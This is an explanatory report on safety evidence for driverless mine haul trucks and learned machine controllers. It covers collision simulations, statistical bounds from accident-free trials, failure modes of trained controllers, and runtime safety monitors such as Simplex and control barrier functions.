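A computer model can hold the mine and the weather constant while changing only the trucks. *A Simulation-Based Risk Assessment Model for Comparative Analysis of Collisions* (Goli, Moniri-Morad and colleagues, 2025) compares three simulated fleets at an open-pit mine in Nevada: all manned, 20% driverless and all driverless. The model uses the mine's layout and traffic data, and US accident records from 2009 to 2021.

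First, they used text analysis to pick out collisions between trucks in the accident records, and calculated an average accident rate per operating mine for each year. They converted this rate, *A*, into an accident probability for each fleet. They then used these probabilities in a simulation in which trucks queue at the shovel, load, drive to the dump and return. The software counted a possible collision whenever a truck reached a junction that another truck occupied. They ran 323 simulations.

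For the morning shift, the average yearly collision probability was 0.2091 with the manned fleet, 0.1882 with the mixed fleet and 0.0174 with the driverless fleet. The driverless figure is 91.7% lower than the manned one.

Most of this difference comes from the formulas that Goli and colleagues used for the accident probabilities:

- **All manned:** *E* × *S* × *A*
- **20% driverless:** *E* × *S* × (0.8*A* + 0.2 × 0.15*A*), or *E* × *S* × 0.83*A*
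- **All driverless:** 0.01*A*

Here *E* is the share of past injuries among drivers with a given amount of experience, and *S* is the share that happened on a given shift. For new drivers on the morning shift, *E* is 0.69 and *S* is 0.52, so the manned formula gives about 0.36*A*. The driverless input is 0.01*A*, which is 97% lower before the simulation starts.

The factor of 0.15 in the second formula comes from assuming that human error causes 85% of truck accidents and that driverless trucks avoid all of those accidents. Goli and colleagues attribute the 85% to the US Bureau of Mines. Komatsu cites what seems to be the same finding, but describes it as the share of coal-mining accidents "at least partially attributable" to human error, which is a much weaker claim. If a driver takes a wet ramp too fast, human error is partly to blame, but a driverless truck can also slide on that ramp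 if nobody lowers its speed limit.

For the fully driverless fleet, the model used an assumed reduction of 99% instead. It also left out *E* and *S*, which makes the result very sensitive to that figure. With the 85% figure, the driverless input would have been 0.15*A*, higher than the manned input of 0.138*A* for new drivers on the night shift, when *S* is 0.20. The model would then have started from the odd assumption that driverless trucks are safer than manned ones in the morning but more dangerous at night.

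The simulation also covers only collisions between trucks. It leaves out water carts, light vehicles, people on foot and the weather, so it cannot show whether automation makes the whole site safer. The results for individual junctions are more useful. In all three cases, collisions were most likely at the junction where trucks enter the mine, followed by the one leading to the digging area. These rankings depend mainly on traffic, so a mine could use a similar model to test a new road layout.

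### Who gains, and who bears new risk?

Driverless fleets improve safety most for truck drivers. In the Jimblebar study, drivers of manned trucks had 136 injuries, most often to the back, neck or shoulders. They had sat for long periods on rough roads, and excavators had dropped heavy rock into their trucks. Removing the driver prevents these injuries regardless of how well the truck drives itself.

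All three injuries recorded with driverless trucks were to people attending to the trucks. One hurt a shoulder while lifting a refuelling hose. Another was injured during a test when the retarder, a device that slows the truck, came on suddenly. The third put a hand into a spinning lidar that looked stationary.

Komatsu claims that no injuries related to autonomous haul trucks have occurred since 2008. That is wrong if it refers to the whole industry, because the water-cart driver in the 2014 collision suffered minor injuries. The claim may be true if it refers only to Komatsu's own trucks, but the company gives no operating hours. Haight and Burgess-Limerick identify the site of the 2014 collision as Jimblebar, the mine that BHP later used as its example of safer haulage.

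The next table shows how the hazards behind the incidents at Jimblebar changed. By the study's averages, manned trucks ran for about 585,000 hours and driverless trucks for about 499,000. If those averages are right, the counts for the two fleets can be roughly compared.

| Main hazard in the incident | Manned trucks | Driverless trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Haul trucks and similar large vehicles on the road | 78 | 29 |
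| Light vehicles | 15 | 5 |
| Machines cleaning up around the excavator | 3 | 66 |
| Road maintenance machines | 5 | 22 |
| Rough, wet or slippery roads | 32 | 116 |

Incidents with haul trucks and light vehicles fell, while those with clean-up and road maintenance machines rose. Part of the increase probably comes from automatic recording, but a rise from 3 incidents to 66 is hard to attribute to recording alone, especially since the trucks' lanes could move into a dozer operator's work area without warning.

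A falling incident rate for the whole mine can hide this shift. Suppose a manned mine has ten serious injuries in a given period, eight to truck drivers and two to other workers in the pit. After automation, the drivers have none and the other workers have three. The mine can truthfully report a 70% drop in serious injuries, even though injuries among the remaining workers have risen by half.

The number of exposed people may also change. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found that automated mines need more specialist maintenance staff, and some of this work takes place on or beside the trucks. A rate per truck hour measures how often the trucks are involved in incidents, but not how much risk each maintenance worker or grader driver faces. To show that risk, a mine would have to publish a separate rate for each group, based on the hours its members spend near the trucks.

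### What a trial without accidents can prove

A company that has just started a trial may have no accidents to compare. It can still work out how high the accident rate could be. Suppose events happen independently at a constant rate *r* per hour. The probability of seeing none in *T* hours is then:

*P*(no events) = *e*^(−*rT*)

The 95% upper bound is the event rate *r* at which *T* hours would pass without an event only 5% of the time. Setting the probability of no events to 0.05 gives *rT* = ln 20, or about 3, so the upper bound is about 3/*T*.

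Suppose a site wants to show that its driverless trucks have a lower near-miss rate than the 2.76 per million hours at Rio Tinto's manned sites. It needs about 1.1 million truck hours (3 ÷ 2.76) without a near miss. Six trucks would take about 30 years to reach that total, assuming each works 6,000 hours a year.

The table repeats the calculation for larger fleets. The last column uses 0.27 per million hours, the rate at Rio Tinto's driverless sites.

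| Trucks | Truck hours per year | Years without a near miss to show a rate below 2.76 | Years without a near miss to show a rate below 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36,000 | 30 | 309 |
| 26 | 156,000 | 7 | 71 |
| 41 | 246,000 | 4.4 | 45 |
| 100 | 600,000 | 1.8 | 19 |

South Flank's 41 trucks could reach the first target in under five years, but a six-truck trial cannot reach it in any realistic time. After one year without a near miss, the upper bound on its rate is still about 83 per million hours, 30 times the manned rate.

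Six driverless trucks would be likely to get through their first year without a near miss even if they were no safer than manned ones. Their chance of doing so would be about 91% at a true rate of 2.76 near misses per million hours, and still 37% at ten times that rate. One near miss would not mean the trial had failed, but the site would then need about 1.7 million hours in total to show a rate below 2.76, which would take the six trucks 48 years.

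The calculation is also somewhat optimistic because it treats all hours as equally dangerous, whereas slides tend to cluster in storms. If a site tests its trucks only in a dry season, the hours are little evidence of how safe they are on wet ramps. The calculation also assumes that the site notices every event. The benchmark of 2.76 depends on how Rio Tinto defined a near miss and how many its drivers reported, so a site with stricter recording could miss the target even if its trucks were safer.

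### What a small trial can show

A short trial is still useful for finding serious faults that happen often. If trucks regularly cross a lane boundary or brake at the wrong moment, a few weeks may be enough to show it.

The site can also stage the situations it wants to study instead of waiting for them. The same rule applies to separate tests, so if staff place a dummy in front of the trucks 300 times and the trucks stop every time, the probability of failure in any one test is below about 3/300, or 1%, with 95% confidence. Six trucks could complete these tests in days. But the result covers only situations like those tested, so the site would need to repeat the tests at night, on slopes, on wet roads and with the truck reversing.

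The site can learn more from precursor events, the smaller failures that could lead to an injury. These include lane breaches, sudden stops, drivers entering a permission line, and crews approaching a truck that nobody has suspended. At Jimblebar's average rate, six driverless trucks would have about 14 lane breaches a year. If a change to the trucks or roads doubled that number, the site might notice within a year, long before it could measure a change in collisions.

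Precursors also show how an accident might develop. In the January 2018 near miss at an intersection, the light vehicle's driver may have trusted the driverless truck to stop. Haight and Burgess-Limerick warn that the same behaviour combined with a loss of traction could plausibly kill someone. If drivers at a site cut in front of trucks 20 times a year, and one hard stop in 100 ends in a slide, the two will coincide about once every five years, assuming they are independent. They could coincide more often than that, because rain makes slides more likely and may make it harder for drivers to see the trucks.

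Some precursors are more informative than others. Fewer sudden stops, for example, might only mean that someone has made the sensors less sensitive. A site should therefore track several types of event together and investigate when the figures improve unexpectedly, as well as when they get worse.

When a site decides whether to move to the next stage, it should give less weight to a period without accidents than to direct tests of the stop functions, an explanation for each serious precursor to an accident, and evidence that crews can handle faults. A small trial can justify adding a few more trucks under close control, but it cannot show that the driverless fleet is safer than the manned one it would replace.

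### Why a software change weakens earlier evidence

The 3/*T* rule also assumes that the rate stays the same over the *T* hours, which may not be true after a major software change. Jimblebar's trucks changed considerably in the years the study covers, so an average over the whole period combines the records of trucks that behaved differently. Early on, a truck that reached a 20 km/h zone would slow abruptly from 60 km/h, which could push it out of its lane. After the 2014 water-cart collision, the industry introduced software that predicts where nearby vehicles are heading, so that trucks can slow down sooner.

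If the 41 trucks at South Flank received a major update to their driving software every six months, each version would run for about 123,000 hours. Even if a version had no near misses, the upper bound on its rate would be about 24 per million hours, almost nine times the manned rate. The fleet would never run one version for enough hours to reach the target.

Hours driven before an update still provide evidence about the roads, the brakes and the crews. A change to the colours on a control-room screen has little effect on how well a truck stops. But if the update changes how the truck detects obstacles, brakes or decides to restart, the site should repeat the tests of those functions and count the accident-free hours from zero.

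## Where are learned controllers used, and how do they fail?

Engineers can read what changed when a supplier updates a hand-written driving rule, but a learned controller contains no such rule, so evidence about its behaviour has to come mostly from tests. Researchers have tried learned controllers on full-size loaders and excavators, but in commercial haulage, the learned parts that suppliers describe mainly recognise objects.

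### Four uses

| Use | What goes in | What comes out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned perception | Camera, lidar or radar data | Labels and positions | Telling dust from a solid object |
| Learned tool control | Joint angles, forces, the shape of the ground | Movements of a bucket, blade or forks | Filling a bucket |
| Learned steering and speed control | Position, speed, tilt | Steering and speed commands | Keeping a tractor on its line |
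| One network from camera to controls | Camera pictures, often with a written instruction | Steering, speed and tool commands together | Unloading a pallet from a lorry |

Many machines use both learned and hand-written control software. *Solving Robotics Tasks with Prior Demonstration via Exploration-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a wheel loader experiment in which a network moved the bucket while a person drove the loader into the pile. The loader filled its bucket in every test, but the experiment did not test whether the network could choose where to drive.

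A learned model can also predict how a vehicle moves without choosing its commands. This could help yard tractors, because a trailer is unstable in reverse. In *High-Speed Forward and Reverse Tractor-Trailer Driving with Learned Vehicle Dynamics*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict a tractor-trailer's motion. A hand-written procedure then tested possible commands in that model and picked good ones. In simulation, the procedure completed the course more often with the trained model than with a physics formula in seven of eight reversing set-ups.

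Learned controllers don't always outperform simple rules. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), a paper about a neural network that steers a real tractor, mentions a learned rudder controller for a container ship. The ship's controller needed more control effort than a standard formula based on the steering error and how fast that error changes.

### Learning from an operator or by trial and error

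In imitation learning, a person does the job while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's commands. Training then works as follows:

1. The network receives a recorded set of readings and calculates a command.
2. The training program compares this with the command the person gave.
3. It adjusts the network's internal settings slightly to reduce the difference.
4. It repeats this many times across all the recordings.

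The trained network tends to give commands like the operator's in situations like those in the recordings. But a small mistake can put the machine in a situation the recordings don't cover, where the network is likely to make a larger mistake. Engineers call this compounding error. According to *Vision Guided Target Conditioned Control for Autonomous Excavation* (2026), predicting a longer sequence of actions at once (an action chunk) reduces the problem.

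If each decision has a 1% chance of sending the machine off course, the machine has a 37% chance of getting through 100 decisions without a mistake. If each decision covers ten steps, the same 100 steps take only ten decisions, and the figure rises to 90%, assuming the chance of a mistake per decision stays the same. But the machine then reacts more slowly to anything that changes during those ten steps.

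In reinforcement learning, engineers write a reward, a formula that scores what the machine does at each step. The software tries different commands, almost at random to begin with, and the training program adjusts the network to make high-scoring commands more likely. The aim is to maximise the average of this total:

*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

Here *r*₀, *r*₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With *γ* = 0.99, a reward 50 steps away counts for about 61% of its full value.

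Training a controller by trial and error takes a huge number of attempts, and many of the early ones fail, so engineers normally run them in simulation. *Towards Learning Boulder Excavation with Hydraulic Excavators* (Grütter, Terenzi and colleagues, 2025) used about eight years of simulated experience to train an excavator to lift boulders. The training started with a rock right in front of the bucket in soft soil and moved to a harder stage each time the success rate passed 80% over 1,000 attempts.

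Engineers can combine reinforcement learning and imitation learning in one machine. The excavator in *From Target Selection to Digging* (2026) uses the first to move to each new digging spot and the second to dig and lift.

### From simulation to a real machine

A controller that works in simulation may fail on the real machine, because the simulator never matches it exactly. Hydraulic machines are especially hard to simulate, since they respond late and unevenly to commands. Lorentz, Egli and colleagues (2026), in *Heavy Metal Acrobatics*, dealt with this on a five-tonne skid-steer loader, a machine that turns by driving its left and right wheels at different speeds:

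1. They measured the loader with a tape measure and truck scales, and built a simple model of its shape and weight.
2. They recorded an hour and a half of driving back and forth, and trained a separate network to predict how the wheels respond to commands.
3. They trained the controllers in simulation, changing the loader's balance and arm position between attempts and adding sensor errors and random pushes.
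4. They ran the finished controllers on the real loader from an ordinary laptop.

Step 3 is called domain randomisation. A controller that works on thousands of slightly different simulated machines is more likely to work on a real one.

Controllers can perform badly if their simulated training leaves out variation such as sensor errors and time delays. In their loader tests, Lorentz and colleagues found that controllers trained without sensor errors were unreliable on the real machine. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* cites a 2018 robot experiment in which the success rate was 89% with randomised time delays in training and 29% without them. Engineers still have to decide what to vary and by how much, so the simulator will omit any condition they don't think of, such as snow.

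### Trials on real machines

In *Heavy Metal Acrobatics*, a learned controller swung a loader up onto its two front wheels, drove it while balancing on them, and landed it softly. Few sites need a loader to do this, but it is a demanding test of control. The researchers compared the learned controller with a conventional one that plans its commands using a model of the machine. The conventional controller balanced the loader about as well, but could not drive it over bumps 75 cm high. The researchers had not adapted it to such ground, so the comparison somewhat favours the learned controller.

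Grütter and colleagues tested their boulder-lifting controller on a 12-ton excavator with an ordinary digging bucket. In *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation*, Kadokawa, Alcantara Tacora and colleagues (2026) used an excavator of the same weight to remove steel obstacles from the ground. Their network chose only four numbers for each dig: two for the position, one for the depth and one for how far to drag the bucket. A hand-written program turned these into a bucket movement.

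Oishi and Ito (2026), in *Integration of Vision-Language-Action Control for Autonomous Forklift Unloading with Limited Real-World Data*, built a single network that turns camera images and a written instruction into steering, speed and fork commands. They tested it on a 1/14-scale model forklift, which had to take a pallet off a model truck and put it down in a zone of a given colour.

| Study | Task | Training | Result | What people did during the task |
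|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorentz and colleagues | Swing a full-size loader onto two wheels | Reinforcement learning in simulation | 34 of 37 attempts | No help reported during the swing-up |
| Grütter and colleagues | Lift boulders with a full-size excavator | Reinforcement learning in simulation | 28 of 40 attempts | Marked the target rock in the camera picture |
| Kadokawa and colleagues | Remove buried obstacles with a full-size excavator | Reinforcement learning in simulation | More than 90% of attempts | Nothing |
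| Oishi and Ito | Unload a pallet with a model forklift | Imitation learning, with 9.4 hours of simulated and 0.8 hours of real driving | 18 of 18 attempts with the best of four versions | Gave the instruction |

A person operating the boulder excavator succeeded in 33 of 40 attempts, and the controller succeeded in 28. With so few attempts, this gap could easily be chance. There is a clearer drop in the controller's average success rate between simulation and reality, from 94% to 70%. The drop was largest for small rocks in hard soil, from 94% to 50%. The bucket often hid these rocks from the sensors just before it reached them. The human operator also lost sight of them but remembered where they were.

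The obstacle-removal controller was reliable but slow, taking about 230 seconds per task compared with about 100 for a human expert. It could not detect when an obstacle had fallen out of the bucket, so it was designed to move cautiously. The camera recorded the ground only between digs, while the bucket was raised, so a person who walked up during a dig, which took about 40 seconds, would not have affected the network's choice.

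To allow for computing time, the model forklift also carried out commands planned from a picture taken 0.2 to 0.4 seconds earlier. At a walking pace of 1.5 metres per second, a full-size forklift would travel 30 to 60 cm in that time. The model forklift got its speed from a motion-capture system in the room, although a full-size truck could usually measure its own speed.

These trials show that learned controllers can do difficult physical work, but they provide little evidence about safety. Even 18 successes in 18 attempts are compatible with a failure rate of about 15%. The forklift's tests also took place in the same two settings as its real training runs, so they reveal little about how it would perform in a new warehouse.

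### What suppliers disclose

A representative of Hexagon, a technology supplier, told North American Mining that many existing haulage systems are "rules-based" and move a truck along a defined route. Hexagon said it was working at several projects on systems that perceive more of their surroundings. The company has an interest in making rival products sound outdated, but its description of existing systems fits the way established fleets behave.

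Suppliers are more open about perception. Applied Intuition's *How Do Autonomous Haul Trucks 'See'?* describes a system that combines lidar with cameras, because some materials reflect so little laser light that lidar can miss them. A patent application, *Automated Object Detection In A Dusty Environment*, describes classifiers trained to tell dust from anything else. But a patent application shows only that someone wanted to protect an idea, so the trucks on sale may not use these classifiers.

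It can also be unclear whether an advertised function uses a learned controller. Some manufacturers sell automatic bucket filling for underground loaders, which could rely on a trained network or on a written rule that raises the bucket when the hydraulic pressure climbs. Caterpillar says it developed a way for trucks to detect ruts in soft, snowy roads and drive through them. Either kind of software could also do this.

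None of these statements describes a haul truck in commercial service with a trained network setting its steering and speed. Suppliers disclose little, so such trucks may still exist. A mine buying a system can ask the supplier which functions use trained software, what data it trained them on, and whether it will retrain them after delivery.

Research projects also combine learned perception with conventional control. *ADAPT* (2025) describes an outdoor forklift for construction sites that loaded and carried pallets with little help, reaching more than 80% of an expert operator's performance. The forklift also worked in light to moderate rain. For many tasks, this combination may give much of the benefit of learning while keeping the driving rules readable.

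### Conditions absent from training

The loader's failures show how narrow the range of reliable behaviour can be. In training, its arm angle varied between 29 and 31 degrees. On the real machine, it succeeded in all 23 attempts at 28 and 31 degrees, but in only 11 of 14 at 34 degrees. In the three failures, it swung too far and the bucket touched the ground. Lorentz and colleagues attribute the failures to the higher arm, which made the machine harder to slow down.

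The controller had no measurement of the arm angle, so it could not adjust for the change. If the angle had made no difference, the chance of all three failures falling in the 34-degree group would have been about 5%, so the evidence that it mattered is suggestive but not conclusive. A loader on a real site changes its arm position and load all day, so engineers would have to train and test the controller across the full range of both.

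Dust is harder to cover because it varies from site to site. The dust patent application proposes separate classifiers for different mined materials and regions, and for driving forwards and in reverse. This could make each classifier more accurate, but the truck has to use the right one. A mine that starts digging a different type of rock may need a new classifier.

More training cannot restore information that the sensors never collected. Visage Technologies' *Why Dust Is One of the Most Complex Problems in Off-Highway Autonomy* explains that software can make up for moderately poor images, but not for a very dirty lens. The company recommends air jets, automatic cleaning and better sensor positions. Glare from a low sun causes a similar problem when it washes out part of the image. More training examples are likely to help when the image is merely unusual, such as one of a familiar road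 under snow.

Snow can also make stopping, the usual cautious response, the wrong one. According to Caterpillar, a truck that stops for a snowy rut can get stuck. But if the software learns to drive through ruts, somebody needs to check that it still stops for a low obstacle half buried in snow, and summer recordings can't be used for that check.

### A badly chosen reward

Reinforcement learning produces whatever behaviour scores well, which may differ from what the engineers wanted. For comparison, the boulder experiment included an earlier digging controller that had been rewarded for collecting soil. In simulation, this controller picked up 86% of small rocks in soft ground, because they came up with the soil, but no large rocks in hard ground.

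Engineers also have to prevent controllers from learning shortcuts. For safety, the skid-steer loader had a rear anti-tip bar and extra wheels on its bucket. Lorentz and colleagues left both out of the simulator so that the controller could not learn to rely on them. Early in training, the simulated loader also propped itself up on its rear underside. This helped it learn the basic movement, and the engineers then gradually increased a penalty to stop this.

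Even with the right reward, a controller can also fail if its training is too short. For the first 460 rounds, the landing controller drove forwards to get the rear wheels down as fast as possible, so the loader hit the ground hard and bounced. It later started reversing just before contact, which softened the landing. A test that only checked whether the loader ended up on four wheels would have passed both versions.

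The sizes of the rewards matter as well. In the boulder training, a successful lift earned 20 points and a failure, including a breach of the simulator's safety limits, cost 0.5. If *p* is the chance of success, and we ignore the smaller rewards, an attempt has a positive average score when:

20*p* > 0.5(1 − *p*)

An attempt gains reward on average whenever its probability of success, *p*, is above about 2.4%. These rewards and penalties are reasonable for a rock in a simulator, where failures do no harm. But a controller trained with the same ratio of reward to penalty for work near people would gain from attempts that almost always go wrong. A much larger penalty for hitting a person would help only if the simulated people moved about as unpredictably as real ones.

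### Confident error

A learned system can be wrong without any sign of doubt. Many classifiers calculate a score for each category they know and convert the scores into percentages. A common formula gives category *i*, with score *zᵢ*, this share:

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*) / (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*zₙ*))

Suppose a classifier knows only dust, rocks and vehicles, and it scores a person in a pale coat 5 for dust, 1 for rocks and 0 for vehicles. The formula that converts these scores to percentages gives dust almost 98%. The percentages always add up to 100, even when the right category is missing, so a high figure can mean only that the other categories fit even worse.

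Taking more pictures may not help. If a classifier misses a person in 1% of pictures and the errors are independent, it will almost never miss the same person in ten pictures in a row. But if it misses the person because a dark jacket blends into dark rock, it will probably miss them in the next nine pictures too. A site should therefore count how many people or objects the system missed, and for how long, as well as how many pictures it got wrong.

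One version of the model forklift made a comparable mistake with its whole task. Its most common failure was to carry the pallet to the wrong colour zone or another unintended place. It succeeded in 7 of 18 attempts, barely more than the six expected if it had picked one of the three zones at random. A supervisor watching such a forklift would see it pick up the pallet and drive off normally, and might realise the mistake only when it put the pallet down.

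### Behaviour that changes after retraining

The only difference from the best version was that Oishi and Ito hadn't trained this network to name the step it was on, such as picking up the pallet or backing out. Without that training, the success rate fell from 100% to 39%, although the recorded driving was the same. The label didn't directly control the forklift, so few people would have guessed that removing it would cause the forklift to put pallets in the wrong place.

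Repeating the same training can produce a different controller, because the network usually starts with random settings. Researchers often train several copies. Kadokawa and colleagues tested three for each method they compared. In *IL-ACT*, Shahna, Kim and colleagues (2026) used three random starts for a simulated 30-ton excavator. They also tried starting from a network already trained on operators' recordings, with mixed results. A site runs only one copy, so it needs test results for that copy as well as the average.

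A new version of a controller can also fail less often overall but introduce new failures. Suppose a supplier replays 1,000 recorded scenes, and the old version fails in 50 and the new one in 30. Of those 30, 20 might be scenes that the old version handled correctly. If all 20 involve people kneeling beside a truck, the mine may be better off with the old version. The supplier has to compare the two versions scene by scene to find these new failures.

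Updates to hand-written software can go wrong too. Haight and Burgess-Limerick report that a software error let a control-room worker override an interlock and tip a truck's load at a closed crusher. An engineer can usually trace such an error to particular lines of code and correct them. Retraining a neural network to fix one mistake may change its response in thousands of unrelated situations, so the supplier has to test those as well.

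### The tumbleweed problem

Older systems have the opposite weakness of treating very different objects alike. The trucks at Jimblebar, for instance, braked for a tumbleweed as they would for a centre divider or an untracked vehicle.

Better maps could solve part of this without any learning. Staff can enter a centre divider in the control system because it stays in one place, and site-awareness equipment identifies the vehicles fitted with it. Tumbleweeds move, so the truck still has to recognise them from sensor data. Applied Intuition argues for cameras on the grounds that a system that cannot tell a person from a rock has to treat every object as the worst case.

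But a truck that can ignore tumbleweeds can also ignore a person it mistakes for one. Let *p* be the chance that an object is a person, *H* the harm of hitting a person, and *B* the harm of braking for nothing. Braking is the better choice when:

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*

The truck should therefore brake if *p* is greater than *B*/(*H* + *B*). If hitting a person is 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the truck should brake even when *p* is only about 1 in 10,000. If the road is so slippery that an unnecessary stop is 100 times as bad as usual, the threshold rises to about 1 in 100. Ignoring the object is then easier to justify, but slowing down before a wet stretch is still safer than relying on the label.

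To show that a classifier is good enough to use the stricter limit, a supplier would need about 30,000 separate objects that the classifier labelled as tumbleweed, none of them a person, by the rule used earlier for tests without a failure. Thousands of pictures of the same plant would not count as separate objects. The tests would also need to include people in positions that make them look like plants, such as crouching behind a bank of earth.

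A less accurate classifier could still be useful for deciding how hard the truck brakes. If the truck has plenty of room, it could brake gently for a probable tumbleweed and brake hard only if the next readings suggest something else. It would still stop for every object but slide less often. If an object appears at close range, the truck has no time to get better readings and must brake as it would for a person.

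## How can a learned controller be kept within safe limits?

Nobody can test a learned controller in every situation it will meet, so engineers also limit what its commands can do. They place a runtime monitor, a simple and separately checked program, between the controller and the vehicle's motors and brakes. The monitor checks whether the vehicle would still be safe after carrying out a command, regardless of why the controller chose it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, recommends this kind of check because realistic learned systems still cannot be completely verified.

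The usual arrangement is called Simplex, part of a wider family of methods called runtime assurance. Besides the learned controller and the monitor, Simplex includes a fallback controller, a simple program that takes over when a limit is near. According to Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Simplex began as a way to try out complex new controllers on safety-critical systems. Aircraft use the same idea to avoid flying into the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives an example in which the fallback is a fixed roll and pull-up manoeuvre.

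If a supplier retrains the learned controller, the monitor can stay as it is, and most of the tests of the monitor remain valid.

### One control cycle

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, built a Simplex system for a delivery robot with a top speed of 1.5 metres per second. The robot had to stay within one metre of its planned path, as it might on a pavement. The software repeats the following cycle 20 times a second:

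1. The main controller proposes a speed and a turning rate.
2. The monitor predicts where the robot would be a fraction of a second later if it carried out the command.
3. The monitor checks whether the fallback controller could bring the robot back to the path from there without breaking the one-metre limit.
4. If it could, the robot carries out the command unchanged. If not, the fallback controller takes over.
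5. The fallback controller keeps control until the robot is well inside the area from which it can recover, and then the main controller resumes.

Step 3 checks whether the robot can still recover, which is a stricter test than whether it is safe now. A haul truck two metres from a pit edge is still on the road, but if it is heading for the edge at 40 km/h, no fallback controller can save it. Step 5 stops the two controllers from swapping control many times a second near the limit.

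The monitor also has to look far enough ahead. In an idealised simulation, looking one cycle (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough to keep the robot within the limit in all 4,000 runs, even though its main controller steered the wrong way for three seconds in each. Jäger and colleagues then injected faults while the real robot drove in circles. The table totals their results for three fallback arrangements on three curves.

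| Look-ahead | Interventions | Violations of the one-metre limit | Greatest distance from the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The mathematical guarantee applied to a simplified model of the robot. The real robot responds less exactly, so it sometimes could not recover from commands that were recoverable in the model. The number of faults varied between tests, so the intervention counts do not show how often the monitor intervened unnecessarily.

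The robot also drove a street route under a controller trained by imitation, with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds. In three of these runs, it strayed no more than 0.41 metres from its path. A haul truck would need a much longer look-ahead because it takes more than three seconds to stop from 40 km/h, even on dry, level ground.

### A speed limit that depends on range and grip

For a vehicle that only has to stop in time, the monitor can use a speed limit. Suppose the sensors reliably detect an obstacle at range *R*, the vehicle takes time *τ* to start braking, and it then slows at a steady rate *a*. At the highest safe speed *v*, the stopping distance derived earlier exactly equals the range:

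*vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*) = *R*

Multiplying by 2*a* and rearranging gives a quadratic equation:

*v*² + 2*aτv* − 2*aR* = 0

Its positive solution is the speed limit:

*v* = −*aτ* + √(*a*²*τ*² + 2*aR*)

With a range of 50 metres, a delay of one second and a deceleration of 3 m/s², the speed limit is −3 + √309, or about 14.6 metres per second (52 km/h). The next table adds a slippery road that halves the deceleration and dust that halves the range.

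| Detection range | Limit at 3 m/s² | Limit at 1.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 52 km/h | 39 km/h |
| 25 m | 35 km/h | 26 km/h |

In each cycle, the monitor compares the speed the learned controller commands with the current limit. If that speed exceeds the limit, the fallback controller slows the vehicle.

The formula holds only for a stationary obstacle. A truck travelling at 52 km/h takes almost six seconds to stop at 3 m/s², and an oncoming light vehicle at 40 km/h would cover about 65 metres in that time. The monitor therefore needs data on oncoming vehicles before they come within sensor range, which is one reason to connect it to the site-awareness system.

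### When the monitor overestimates grip

The speed limit is safe only if the truck can decelerate at the rate *a*. Suppose the monitor uses a value of 3 m/s² and allows 52 km/h, but the road is slippery and the truck can manage only 1.5 m/s². The truck then needs 85 metres to stop and would reach an obstacle 50 metres away at about 37 km/h, even though the monitor had checked every command correctly.

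A fairly small error in estimating grip can halve the deceleration available on a slope. On a 10% descent, a friction coefficient of 0.41 allows a deceleration of 3 m/s², and one of 0.25 allows 1.5 m/s². The deceleration falls by a larger proportion than the friction, which drops by about 40%, because the downhill pull of gravity stays the same.

Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, measured the effect of such errors in a simulated car cornering near the limit of its tyres. The true friction coefficient was 0.72. The car left its lane in 73% of trials when the safety software assumed 0.92, and in 17% when it assumed 0.52. Underestimating grip was not always safe because the software also steered, and its corrections were wrong for a car with more grip than it assumed. With the stopping formula, underestimating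 grip only makes the vehicle slower.

Errors of up to about 0.1 caused no violations. Sahin and colleagues also tried assuming the worst grip within 10% of the estimate. On 11 tracks not used in training, this lowered the average speed by about 3%, which seems a small loss for a margin of error.

A 10% margin doesn't help much if a water cart has just soaked the ramp ahead. *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025) updates its estimate of grip as a simulated car drives, but measurements from a dry road give little warning of a wet one. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) simulates this problem on a highway, where the software detects the lower grip only when the car enters the slippery stretch. By then, braking may not be enough to avoid an obstacle there. At a mine, the lower speed limit suggested earlier for driving behind water carts would slow a truck before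 it reached the wet ramp.

### Control barrier functions

Stopping distance is only one of the things a monitor may need to limit. Control barrier functions offer a general method that can also cover the distance to a lane edge, the tilt of a machine or the angle of a joint. Engineers choose a function *h* that measures the safety margin. It is positive when the vehicle is safe and zero at the limit. The software accepts a command only if the margin changes at a rate that satisfies:

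d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*

Here *γ* is a positive constant. The condition allows the margin to shrink quickly far from the limit, where *h* is large, but only slowly near the limit and not at all at the limit. A vehicle that starts safe therefore stays safe, provided the model of the vehicle is accurate and at least one available command always meets the condition.

If a command fails the test, the software changes it as little as necessary, as *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains. Engineers therefore call the software a safety filter. *A Modular Dual-Arm Apple Harvesting Robot with Enhanced Field Performance* (2026) describes a simple filter that keeps a robot's joints within their range of movement by using the remaining travel in each direction as *h*.

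For a truck approaching a stationary obstacle at distance *s*, *h* can be the distance left over after a full stop:

*h* = *s* − *vτ* − *v*²/(2*a*)

The margin shrinks as the truck gets closer and grows as it slows down. Working out its rate of change and putting it into the condition gives the highest acceleration the filter allows:

*u* ≤ (*γh* − *v*)/(*τ* + *v*/*a*)

The table shows the result for a truck at 12 metres per second (43 km/h), with *a* = 3 m/s², *τ* = 1 second and *γ* = 0.5 per second.

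| Distance to the obstacle | Margin *h* | Highest acceleration allowed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 m | 40 m | +1.6 m/s² | The truck may speed up |
| 60 m | 24 m | 0 | The truck may hold its speed |
| 46 m | 10 m | −1.4 m/s² | The truck must brake gently |
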